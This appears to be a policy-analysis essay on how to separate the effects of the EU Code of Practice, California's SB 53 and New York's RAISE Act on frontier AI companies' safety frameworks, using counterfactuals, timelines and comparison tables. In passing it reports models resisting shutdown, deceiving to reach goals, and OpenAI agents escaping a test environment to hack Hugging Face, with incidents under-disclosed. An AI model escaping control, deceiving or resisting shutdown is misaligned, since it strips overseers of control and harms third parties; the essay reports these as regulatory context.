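# Separating the effects of the frontier AI rules that arrived together in 2025

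## The 2025 rules and the question of what each one changed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies make them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 among the examples as of March 2025. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the European Union, California and New York issued new safety rules for these companies. Over the same period, several of the companies rewrote their own safety policies, and their models kept improving. If a company handles safety differently now than it did in early 2025, at least five things could be the reason. They came so close together that their separate effects are difficult, and in places impossible, to work out.

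### One framework, four explanations

On 22 September 2025 Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, called it the company's most comprehensive approach yet. DeepMind added a warning threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models so good at changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings that someone could use them to do severe harm. It extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' attempts to redirect them or shut them down. Safety reviews, which had applied to public launches, would now also cover large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research. DeepMind also described in more detail how it decides whether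 a risk is acceptable.

One possible explanation for DeepMind's update is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, along with the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies may follow to show that they meet the Act's demands on general-purpose models. Google had signed the Code, and the Act's duties for these models had taken effect seven weeks earlier. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They must also set out how they determine whether a risk is acceptable. DeepMind's new version includes both harmful manipulation and an account of how it determines whether a risk is acceptable.

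A legislator in Sacramento would point to SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed one week after DeepMind's announcement. A week too late, on the face of it. But companies can read bills, and this one was close to its final form: the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is an analysis of the text as it stood on 5 September. Under SB 53 large developers must publish a framework, and the framework must cover the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers. That looks a lot like DeepMind's extension of its reviews. (A colleague in Albany could put in a word for the RAISE Act, New York's similar law, which was still waiting for the governor's signature.)

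The company executive has an explanation that doesn't involve any law, and Flynn and colleagues don't mention one. They credit research on manipulation, lessons from earlier versions and work with experts in industry, academia and government. The executive could also point to DeepMind's release schedule. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the first framework to May 2024, the second to February 2025, the third to September 2025 and version 3.1 to April 2026. The gaps are nine, seven and seven months. At that pace, a new version was due in the autumn of 2025 anyway.

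The fourth explanation, from a model evaluator (someone who tests models for dangerous abilities), is that the models had changed. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a news report from the same day, discussed DeepMind's revision alongside tests in which recent models had plotted and deceived to reach their goals. A laboratory that sees such results has a reason to rewrite its framework whatever the law requires. The February version already covered deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

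All four could be right at once. DeepMind gave its own reasons and didn't mention the law, but that doesn't settle much, because a company would usually rather present a change as its own good judgement than as compliance, while officials are tempted to credit the law.

### Effects and what data can reveal about them

The word "effect" has a fairly strict meaning here. The effect of the Code on DeepMind's framework is the difference between the framework that DeepMind published and the one it would have published that September without the Code, with everything else the same. If Y stands for whatever one chooses to measure, say the number of risks that the framework covers, then:

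effect of the Code = Y(with the Code, all else the same) − Y(without the Code, all else the same)

The first term comes from a document that anyone can download. The second is the counterfactual, the document that would have existed without the rule, which can't be observed. Estimating an effect therefore means estimating that document, and methods differ in what they use in its place.

A before-and-after comparison uses the February version of a company's framework to estimate what the September version would have been without the Code. That would work if nothing else that mattered had changed in between, but SB 53 had nearly passed and the models had improved. Each is a confounder, meaning something that distorts the apparent effect because it influences both the presumed cause and the outcome, or because it arrives together with the cause. SB 53 was a confounder for the Code because it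 arrived at about the same time. Model capability probably influenced both cause and outcome, because better models gave companies a reason to revise their frameworks and legislators a reason to legislate. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's lawmakers cite advances in model capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk as something the act is meant to address.

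The phrase "all else the same" causes a further difficulty. Suppose that either the Code or SB 53 alone would have led DeepMind to extend its reviews to internal use. Removing just one of them would change nothing, because the other would still be reason enough. Each rule then has an effect of zero, while their joint effect is the whole change. Separate effects therefore need not add up to the total, and the question of how much credit belongs to the Code can lack a single answer even for somebody who knows every counterfactual.

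Identification is the question of whether the available data, however much of it there is, could in principle reveal an effect under stated assumptions. A failure of identification is different from a shortage of data, though the two are easily confused. Suppose someone scores every company's framework out of 100, and the average rises by 12 points over the second half of 2025. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) lists five companies to which SB 53 applies in practice: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. With only five companies, the 12-point estimate is unreliable, because a new head of policy at one of them could account for much of the rise. This shortage of data will ease with time, as more companies grow large enough to be covered and all of them publish more documents. With fifty companies, the estimate would be reliable.

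But if all fifty had the Code and SB 53 in view at the same moment, the 12 could come entirely from the Code, entirely from SB 53, or six from each. Adding a fifty-first company in the same position would not rule out any of these possibilities. Separating the two effects requires either a different kind of data, such as data on a company that only one of the rules covers, or an assumption that someone is willing to defend. For example, if we assume that DeepMind would have kept publishing at the same pace without any new rules, then the rules had roughly no effect on when the third version appeared. We still could not infer their effect on its content, which is of more interest.

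### Publishing, acting and harm

The outcome considered so far has been a document, but people usually want to know whether companies behave more carefully and whether fewer people get hurt. Discussions of the 2025 rules often conflate these outcomes. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom credited SB 53 with baseline requirements for "deploying safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence", though most of the law's duties concern what companies must write down and whom they must tell. The legislature had been more careful, declaring an intent to create transparency and adding that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

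Published documents are the easiest outcome to study, but the public record has gaps. A signatory of the Code sends its full framework to the EU's AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or mitigate risk.

What companies do is much harder to see. Outsiders mostly have to take DeepMind's word, for example, on whether it reviews its large internal deployments. SB 53 does require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and METR explains that each violation risks a fine of up to a million dollars. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency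 Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but these are exempt from the state's public records law. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

A company's published commitments and its conduct could even move in opposite directions. Once a published promise is binding, a cautious lawyer may advise promising less, so a company's 2026 framework could contain fewer commitments even if its conduct stayed the same or improved. A longer framework might reflect little more than an increase in the number of required topics.

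The kind of harm that these rules mainly address is nearly unobservable. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an accident is 2 per cent a year without the law and that the law halves it, which would be a very good result for any safety rule. The chance of getting through five years with no accident would then be about 95 per cent with the law and about 90 per cent without it. Five years without an accident are likely either way, so they would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. An accident-free record would have to last about 295 years to favour the halved risk over the original one by twenty to one. Even that figure assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic in a field where the models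 change every few months. An accident in the second year would be little more informative, since one event is compatible with both rates.

The natural alternative is to count smaller incidents, of which there are many. The executive order describes AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. But a law that requires companies to report incidents will raise the number of known incidents even if the true number falls. California has no earlier official series for comparison, and the Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly summaries only from January 2027. Those figures will be anonymised and aggregated, so nobody will be able to compare companies. In his order, Newsom also asked for advice on widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases of lost control. There may be good reasons to widen it, but the numbers before and after the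 change would measure different things.

### A law meant to produce evidence

This matters more because California meant SB 53 to produce evidence as well as improve safety. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, called for regulation that followed an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The working group he then convened produced the California report of June 2025, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that bring out information for later rules to use. The legislature took up the idea in its findings, which refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment".

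*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the latest account of this reasoning. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management, making them disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have already followed the model, and the report suggests that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy too. Some of the co-authors are describing their own design, since Scott Singer, the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was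 one of the California report's three leaders.

SB 53 should yield a good deal of evidence about what AI models can do, which tests companies run and what goes wrong, but it is poorly set up to provide evidence about its own effects. California applied the duties to every large developer on the same day, which left no group of similar companies to compare them with. Its Department of Technology must look at recent evidence every year, but the recommendations it owes the legislature are about which models and companies the law should cover, not whether the duties work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the approach. They noted that medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but that the science of AI was too immature for so narrow a standard, so they also counted case studies, simulations and reasoned projections as evidence. That broader standard is sensible for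 choosing a first law, but it is less help in finding out what the law did.

Governments are now choosing a second round of rules. In a September 2026 order, Newsom asked about the "potential efficacy" of amendments to California's AI safety laws, but none of the four items the order lists is an estimate of what SB 53 has achieved so far. Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies, continuing outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills from these recommendations, according to remarks by Newsom reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra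 has called the proposals a starting point.

In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to loosening certain AI rules, according to EUbusiness (2026) in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*. But in August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads as a sign of active enforcement. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with misbehaving AI agents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Elsewhere, dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI systems, Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

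These decisions require estimates of different effects. To judge what it would lose by weakening the Code, Brussels needs to know the Code's effect with SB 53 still in force, which could be small even if the Code changed the companies' behavior first. A state considering copying SB 53 needs to know the effect of one more such law on companies already subject to several. Only a government deciding whether to have rules of this kind at all can rely on the joint effect.

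## The dates on which each rule could begin to act

Comparing company behaviour before and after a rule requires a dividing date, and none of these rules has a single obvious one. Companies could read drafts of each rule for months before it was final. They then had more time before any duty applied, from about three weeks for the Code to a year for the RAISE Act. In the EU, the power to punish a breach came a year after the duties applied.

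The table lists the main dates. The Code is voluntary, so the last three entries in its row are for the AI Act's duties on model providers.

| Rule | First draft or bill | Near-final text | Adoption or signature | Application | Enforcement | First use of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 14 November 2024 | 11 March 2025 (third draft) | 10 July 2025 (publication) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 24 August 2026 (requests for information) |
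| SB 53 | Early 2025; transparency duties added 9 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | None reported by early December 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Early 2025 | June 2025 (passage, before a later rewrite) | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |

### How the three rules took shape

Work on the Code began in October 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the AI Act. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. With the second draft, the Commission announced a workshop for model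 providers in the week of 20 January 2025.

The third draft of the Code of Practice came about three weeks later than planned. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the AI Act's deadline for the final Code as 2 May 2025, but the Code was not published until 10 July, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that waited for the final text therefore had 23 days before the Act's duties applied.

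For the next year model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that year the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they managed risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). It planned to continue these talks after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when talking was not enough. Those powers allow the Office to demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

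The Office began with the mildest of its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler recounts. The requests included extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk (the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). More than 30 companies received them, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The answers would be valuable to anyone studying what makes companies change, but they would concern changes that followed the incidents, which are a separate cause from the Act.

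Under Article 111 of the Act, a company that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. This later deadline affects paperwork about a particular model more than a company's safety framework, because a single new model is enough to bring the company under the duty to manage systemic risk.

SB 53 started as a narrower bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, one day before the Code came out, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced that he was adding transparency duties for the largest AI companies. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes duties to publish safety protocols and to report the most serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. In the final law, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Newsom signed the bill on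 29 September, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. The attorney general could seek penalties from that day, because California had no equivalent of the EU's year without enforcement.

Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This looks like the sort of event the law was for, but the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

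California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a case brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, both far older than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

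If OpenAI now becomes more careful, the cause may be the hack, the lawsuit or the older laws rather than SB 53. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California was beginning to implement the law and still had to decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any transparency duties. The bill was tougher than the law New York eventually got. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, explains that it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it in the new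 year to bring it closer to California's law.

She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows how much New York borrowed from California. The law now uses California's two classes of developer, with heavier duties for those with revenue of at least $500 million. It also adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowers the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Some differences remain, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

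A company preparing for the RAISE Act in August 2025 was preparing for a version of the law that never took effect. A developer with huge computing bills and little revenue might have prepared for duties that ended up not applying to it. After December 2025, preparing for most of the RAISE Act meant doing what SB 53 already required, so if a company changed its conduct in 2026, the change itself would provide little evidence of whether New York's law had contributed.

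New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have to register by the same day, so at least one form will be filled in before the law applies. State officials opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

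### Why companies move before they have to

An anticipation effect is a change that companies make before a rule binds, because they expect it to. Whether it is worth moving early depends on how likely the rule is and on what it costs to be late. Suppose that a company could revise its safety framework now at a cost of C(now). If it waits and the rule does arrive, it will have to do the same work in a hurry, at a cost of C(late), which includes any fine or delayed product launch. Let p be the probability that the rule will bind in roughly its present form. On average, moving early is cheaper when:

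C(now) < p × C(late)

If the revision costs $2 million now and $3 million later, the company should move once it thinks the rule is more than two-thirds likely. (These figures are only for illustration. Real companies also care about their reputations, and few of them would put a number on p.)

When a first draft appears, p is hard to judge and the wording may change, so a sensible company mostly does things that take few resources. It reads the draft, works out which teams would have to do what, and tries to influence the text. A company that is slow at this stage loses little except the chance to shape it.

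Once a bill's text is nearly final, a company knows fairly well what it would have to do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, so the companies that lobbied presumably knew its terms. But p, the probability that the text becomes law, can still be well below one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after the legislature passed it, and Hochul had New York's bill rewritten.

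Signing a bill removes most of that doubt but leaves companies little time to prepare. SB 53 began to apply 94 days after Newsom signed it, which is not long for a large company to agree on new procedures for testing models and reporting incidents. A company that expected the work to take six months had to start before he signed.

A company that has done nothing is in breach as soon as a duty applies, but the consequences vary. In the EU they were minor for the first year, when the AI Office could only talk to providers, though a provider that ignored those talks would still have made a poor impression on an office that could fine it from August 2026. The maximum EU fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is $1.5 billion for a company with turnover of $50 billion, while a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. On fines alone, companies should have worried much more about August 2026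 than about January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

After enforcement begins, companies are still learning how strictly an authority will read the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months would shape whether providers treated the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. If so, some of the AI Act's effect will have come only after the letters of 24 August.

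The Commission offered companies that signed the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that showed compliance in other ways. This gave companies a reason to adopt the Code's practices in 2025, a year before anyone could fine them for not doing so.

All of this shifts the effect of a rule away from its legal date. For example, a law might require frameworks to cover eight risks from 1 January, and a company whose framework covers five might add the other three in October in anticipation. Someone who compares the company's December and January frameworks will find no difference and may conclude that the law did nothing, though it caused the whole change. If they compare September with October instead, they will find the change but could easily credit it to another rule that arrived that autumn.

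Anticipating a rule can also lead companies to do things legislators didn't want. The AI Act's later deadline for older models gave companies a reason to release a model in July 2025 instead of September, since the July model would have two more years to comply. If any company acted on this, the Act's early effect on that company was to bring a launch forward.

A rule can also have an effect without producing a change on any date. Wiener presented SB 53 as putting into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made to test their models and keep safety protocols. If the companies would have kept those commitments anyway, turning them into law achieved little. But if one of them would have dropped a commitment in 2027 to keep up with a competitor, the law's effect is to keep that commitment in place. A researcher would see no change in either case.

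### Which date to use for DeepMind's framework

The next table shows how far each possible start date lies from 22 September 2025, the day of DeepMind's third framework.

| Start date chosen | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-final text | 195 days before | 17 days before | About three months before |
| Adoption or signature | 74 days before | 7 days after | 88 days after |
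| Application | 51 days before | 101 days after | 466 days after |
| Enforcement | 314 days after | 101 days after | 466 days after |

Which rules could have influenced DeepMind's framework depends on the date from which each rule is counted. If it is the application date, only the EU's duties were in place, so any effect of regulation would be attributed to the EU. Signature dates give the same result, although SB 53 was signed only a week after the framework was published. If rules count from their near-final text, all three could have had an effect. If they count from enforcement, none could have, which leaves DeepMind's own judgement and the improvement in its models as the explanations.

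The near-final text is probably the most reasonable of these choices, because by then a company knows roughly what it will have to do. But the publication date is the wrong day to count back from, because DeepMind must have decided on the changes some time earlier, and outsiders don't know how long the revision took. If work began three months before publication, in late June, DeepMind had the third draft of the Code and could have seen the bill that New York had just passed, but SB 53 did not yet contain transparency duties. If work began six weeks before, in August, both the final Code and the expanded SB 53 were available. SB 53 could therefore have influenced the changes only if DeepMind worked fairly quickly or changed its plans along the way.

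The starting point of the comparison is uncertain too. Drafts of the Code may already have influenced DeepMind's second framework, from February 2025, which seems the natural baseline. Two drafts were out by then, and the workshop for model providers had been due to take place in January. If the drafts did influence that framework, comparing it with the September version will make the Code look weaker than it was. DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, is older than any draft. Using it as the baseline would avoid this problem but lengthen the gap, during which the models improved a great deal and DeepMind learned from its own experience.

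### Doubts about whether the state laws would survive

While the states were writing their laws, a provision in President Trump's main tax and spending package, the "Big Beautiful Bill", would have prevented them from regulating AI. At the start of July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. About a week later Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53, which he described as building on that vote. The vote made it more likely that any state law would last long enough to affect companies.

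The executive order of 11 December 2025 set out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and directed the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. Levi and colleagues add that a state could lose some federal funding if the Department of Commerce found its law too burdensome. An executive order cannot overturn a state law by itself; that takes a court or Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 came into force on schedule three weeks after it. But a company deciding how much to spend on complying with either law now had to consider that the law might be overturned.

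In the earlier example, suppose the order lowered a company's estimate of p from 90 to 60 per cent. The expected cost of waiting would fall from $2.7 million to $1.8 million, while acting at once would still cost $2 million. The company would have prepared in November, but in late December it would prefer to wait.

The real shift may have been smaller. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, thought a federal challenge to the RAISE Act was likely but still advised companies to start putting the necessary policies in place. In the spring of 2026, DWT, another law firm, gave much the same advice while warning that both state laws could be prime targets. Law firms earn money from clients who prepare, but the advice makes sense when being late is costly and much of the work is useful anyway.

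If a company has to write a framework for the EU, having one ready for California takes little extra work, and even a modest chance that SB 53 survives justifies it. The executive order did not change the Code, so it should have discouraged preparation mainly for duties found only in state law and had little effect on preparation for those the Code also covers.

The EU's dates were also uncertain, and in the end only some of them were delayed. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models began on the original date. A company that had held back in the hope of a general delay would have gained time for its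 high-risk systems but not for its general-purpose models.

Doubt about whether a law will take effect weakens its influence in advance, but can make its effect easier to detect. When everyone is sure that a law is coming, companies adapt over many months and no single date stands out. When they are unsure, more of them wait, and if the law survives, their changes cluster around the day it applies. The executive order may have caused this clustering for requirements specific to the RAISE Act, such as the 72-hour deadline. It can't have made the effects of the duties that New York shares with California much easier to detect, because it cast doubt on both laws at once and most of the work for one was also work for the other.

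## Company safety frameworks as both cause and result

The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all centre on a duty to have a safety framework, and the leading companies had been writing frameworks since 2023. California borrowed from the companies, which is partly why New York could borrow so much from California. A framework published in 2026 may therefore reflect the influence of laws that were themselves partly based on earlier company frameworks.

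### From the first frameworks to the Paris deadline

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, putting into practice an idea METR had introduced that year. Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if it couldn't do that in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote similar frameworks.

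Governments turned what three companies were already doing into a voluntary industry commitment. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publishing a framework by the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. If they changed their approach, they would publicly explain why.

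Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that published frameworks around the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. DeepMind issued its second version the same month. xAI released a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

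The next table compares these frameworks with the date on which each law's text was nearly final.

| Date | Framework or revision | Code (11 March 2025) | RAISE Act (June 2025) | SB 53 (5 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | Before | Before | Before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Before | Before | Before |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version; xAI, draft; others for the Paris deadline | Before | Before | Before |
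| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, revision | After | Before | Before |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, revision | After | Before | Before |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta, revision | After | After | Before |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, first full version | After | After | Before |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | After | After | After |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore can't have caused companies to write the frameworks for Paris. The Code is slightly more likely to have contributed, since two of its drafts were already out, but the Seoul deadline is enough to explain the timing. Of the 2025 revisions, only DeepMind's came after all three near-final texts. Meta's came four days after the final Code and five days after Senator Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53, which is hardly enough time to respond to either. However, Meta had already had four months to read the Code's third draft.

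Revision dates don't show how much a company changed. According to Anthropic, its revision of 14 May 2025 amended a single footnote to widen the group of insiders that one of its security standards did not have to stop. Counting revisions as a sign of effort would give that footnote as much weight as DeepMind's rewrite.

### How the laws came to resemble the frameworks

In SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing frameworks as good practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. By its own account, then, the legislature intended much of the law to make an existing practice general and reliable.

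*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". It compares six state bills with the Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, and finds that the more modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the most demanding failed. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that duty. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept one.

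If bills tend to pass only when they require little that the leading companies don't already do, the laws available for study are those that should change these companies least. A small measured effect on Anthropic or DeepMind would then be a poor guide to what a tougher law would do, or to how the same law affects a company that never had a safety framework.

The copying also continues after a law passes. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so when enough companies improve their practices, the others have something new to address even if the legislature doesn't amend the law. Model documents make the sources of a framework harder to separate. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. METR had based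 an earlier version on the Code's third draft. If a company borrowed a paragraph from the example, it might be hard to tell whether the wording came from the Code or from a competitor's policy.

### Frameworks in a cause-and-effect diagram

A company's safety framework can help shape a law, be the means by which a law affects the company, or make the company safer without any law. Which of these roles it plays depends partly on when the company wrote it. In the diagram below, "earlier framework" means a version written before anyone could have reacted to the law, and "later framework" means one written afterwards.

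- Earlier framework → law. Legislators copied its form.
- Earlier framework → practice. The company built safeguards because it had promised to.
- Law → later framework → practice. The company added promises because of the law, and then kept them.
- Law → practice. The law also protected whistleblowers and required incident reports, which could change conduct whatever the framework contained.

Some evidence supports the second line. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, before the AI Act's duties for model providers or either state law applied. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, but the timing is consistent with its account.

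The earlier framework is a confounder because it influences both the law and the company's practice. The later framework is a mediator, meaning that part of the law's effect passes through it. A researcher should adjust for the earlier framework but not the later one. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same name and web address.

Suppose a company now runs ten safety tests before each launch. It promised six of them in its earlier framework and would have kept running them without the law. It added three to its framework because of the law. It runs the tenth because an engineer, whom the law now protects as a whistleblower, insisted on it. The law therefore added four tests. The table shows what three studies would find if each compared this company with a different company not covered by the law.

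| Company used for comparison | Tests it runs | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| No framework at all | 0 | 10 |
| The same framework as the covered company has today | 9 | 1 |
| The same framework as the covered company had before the law | 6 | 4 |

A study that ignores frameworks wrongly attributes to the law six tests that the company had already promised. Holding today's framework constant understates the law's effect, because it leaves out the three tests that the law caused through the framework. Only the comparison based on the earlier framework gives the right answer.

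Only some companies have a framework from before the Code's first draft that can serve as a baseline. DeepMind and OpenAI both had one well before that draft, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a version from 15 October 2024, a month before it. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks after two drafts were already in circulation, so even those frameworks may reflect the Code's influence. For SB 53, the February 2025 versions are a reasonable baseline, though companies had spent much of 2024 arguing about SB 1047, which may have influenced what they wrote.

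The example also assumes that the company would have kept its six promised tests without the law. If the law stopped it from dropping any of them, those tests should count towards the law's effect too. Anthropic cited this benefit in December 2025 when it announced its plans for complying with SB 53, writing that companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments as models improved or competition grew. To estimate this part of the effect, a researcher needs to know how companies' promises were changing before the law could have influenced them.

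### What companies promised and what they took back

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the promises. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

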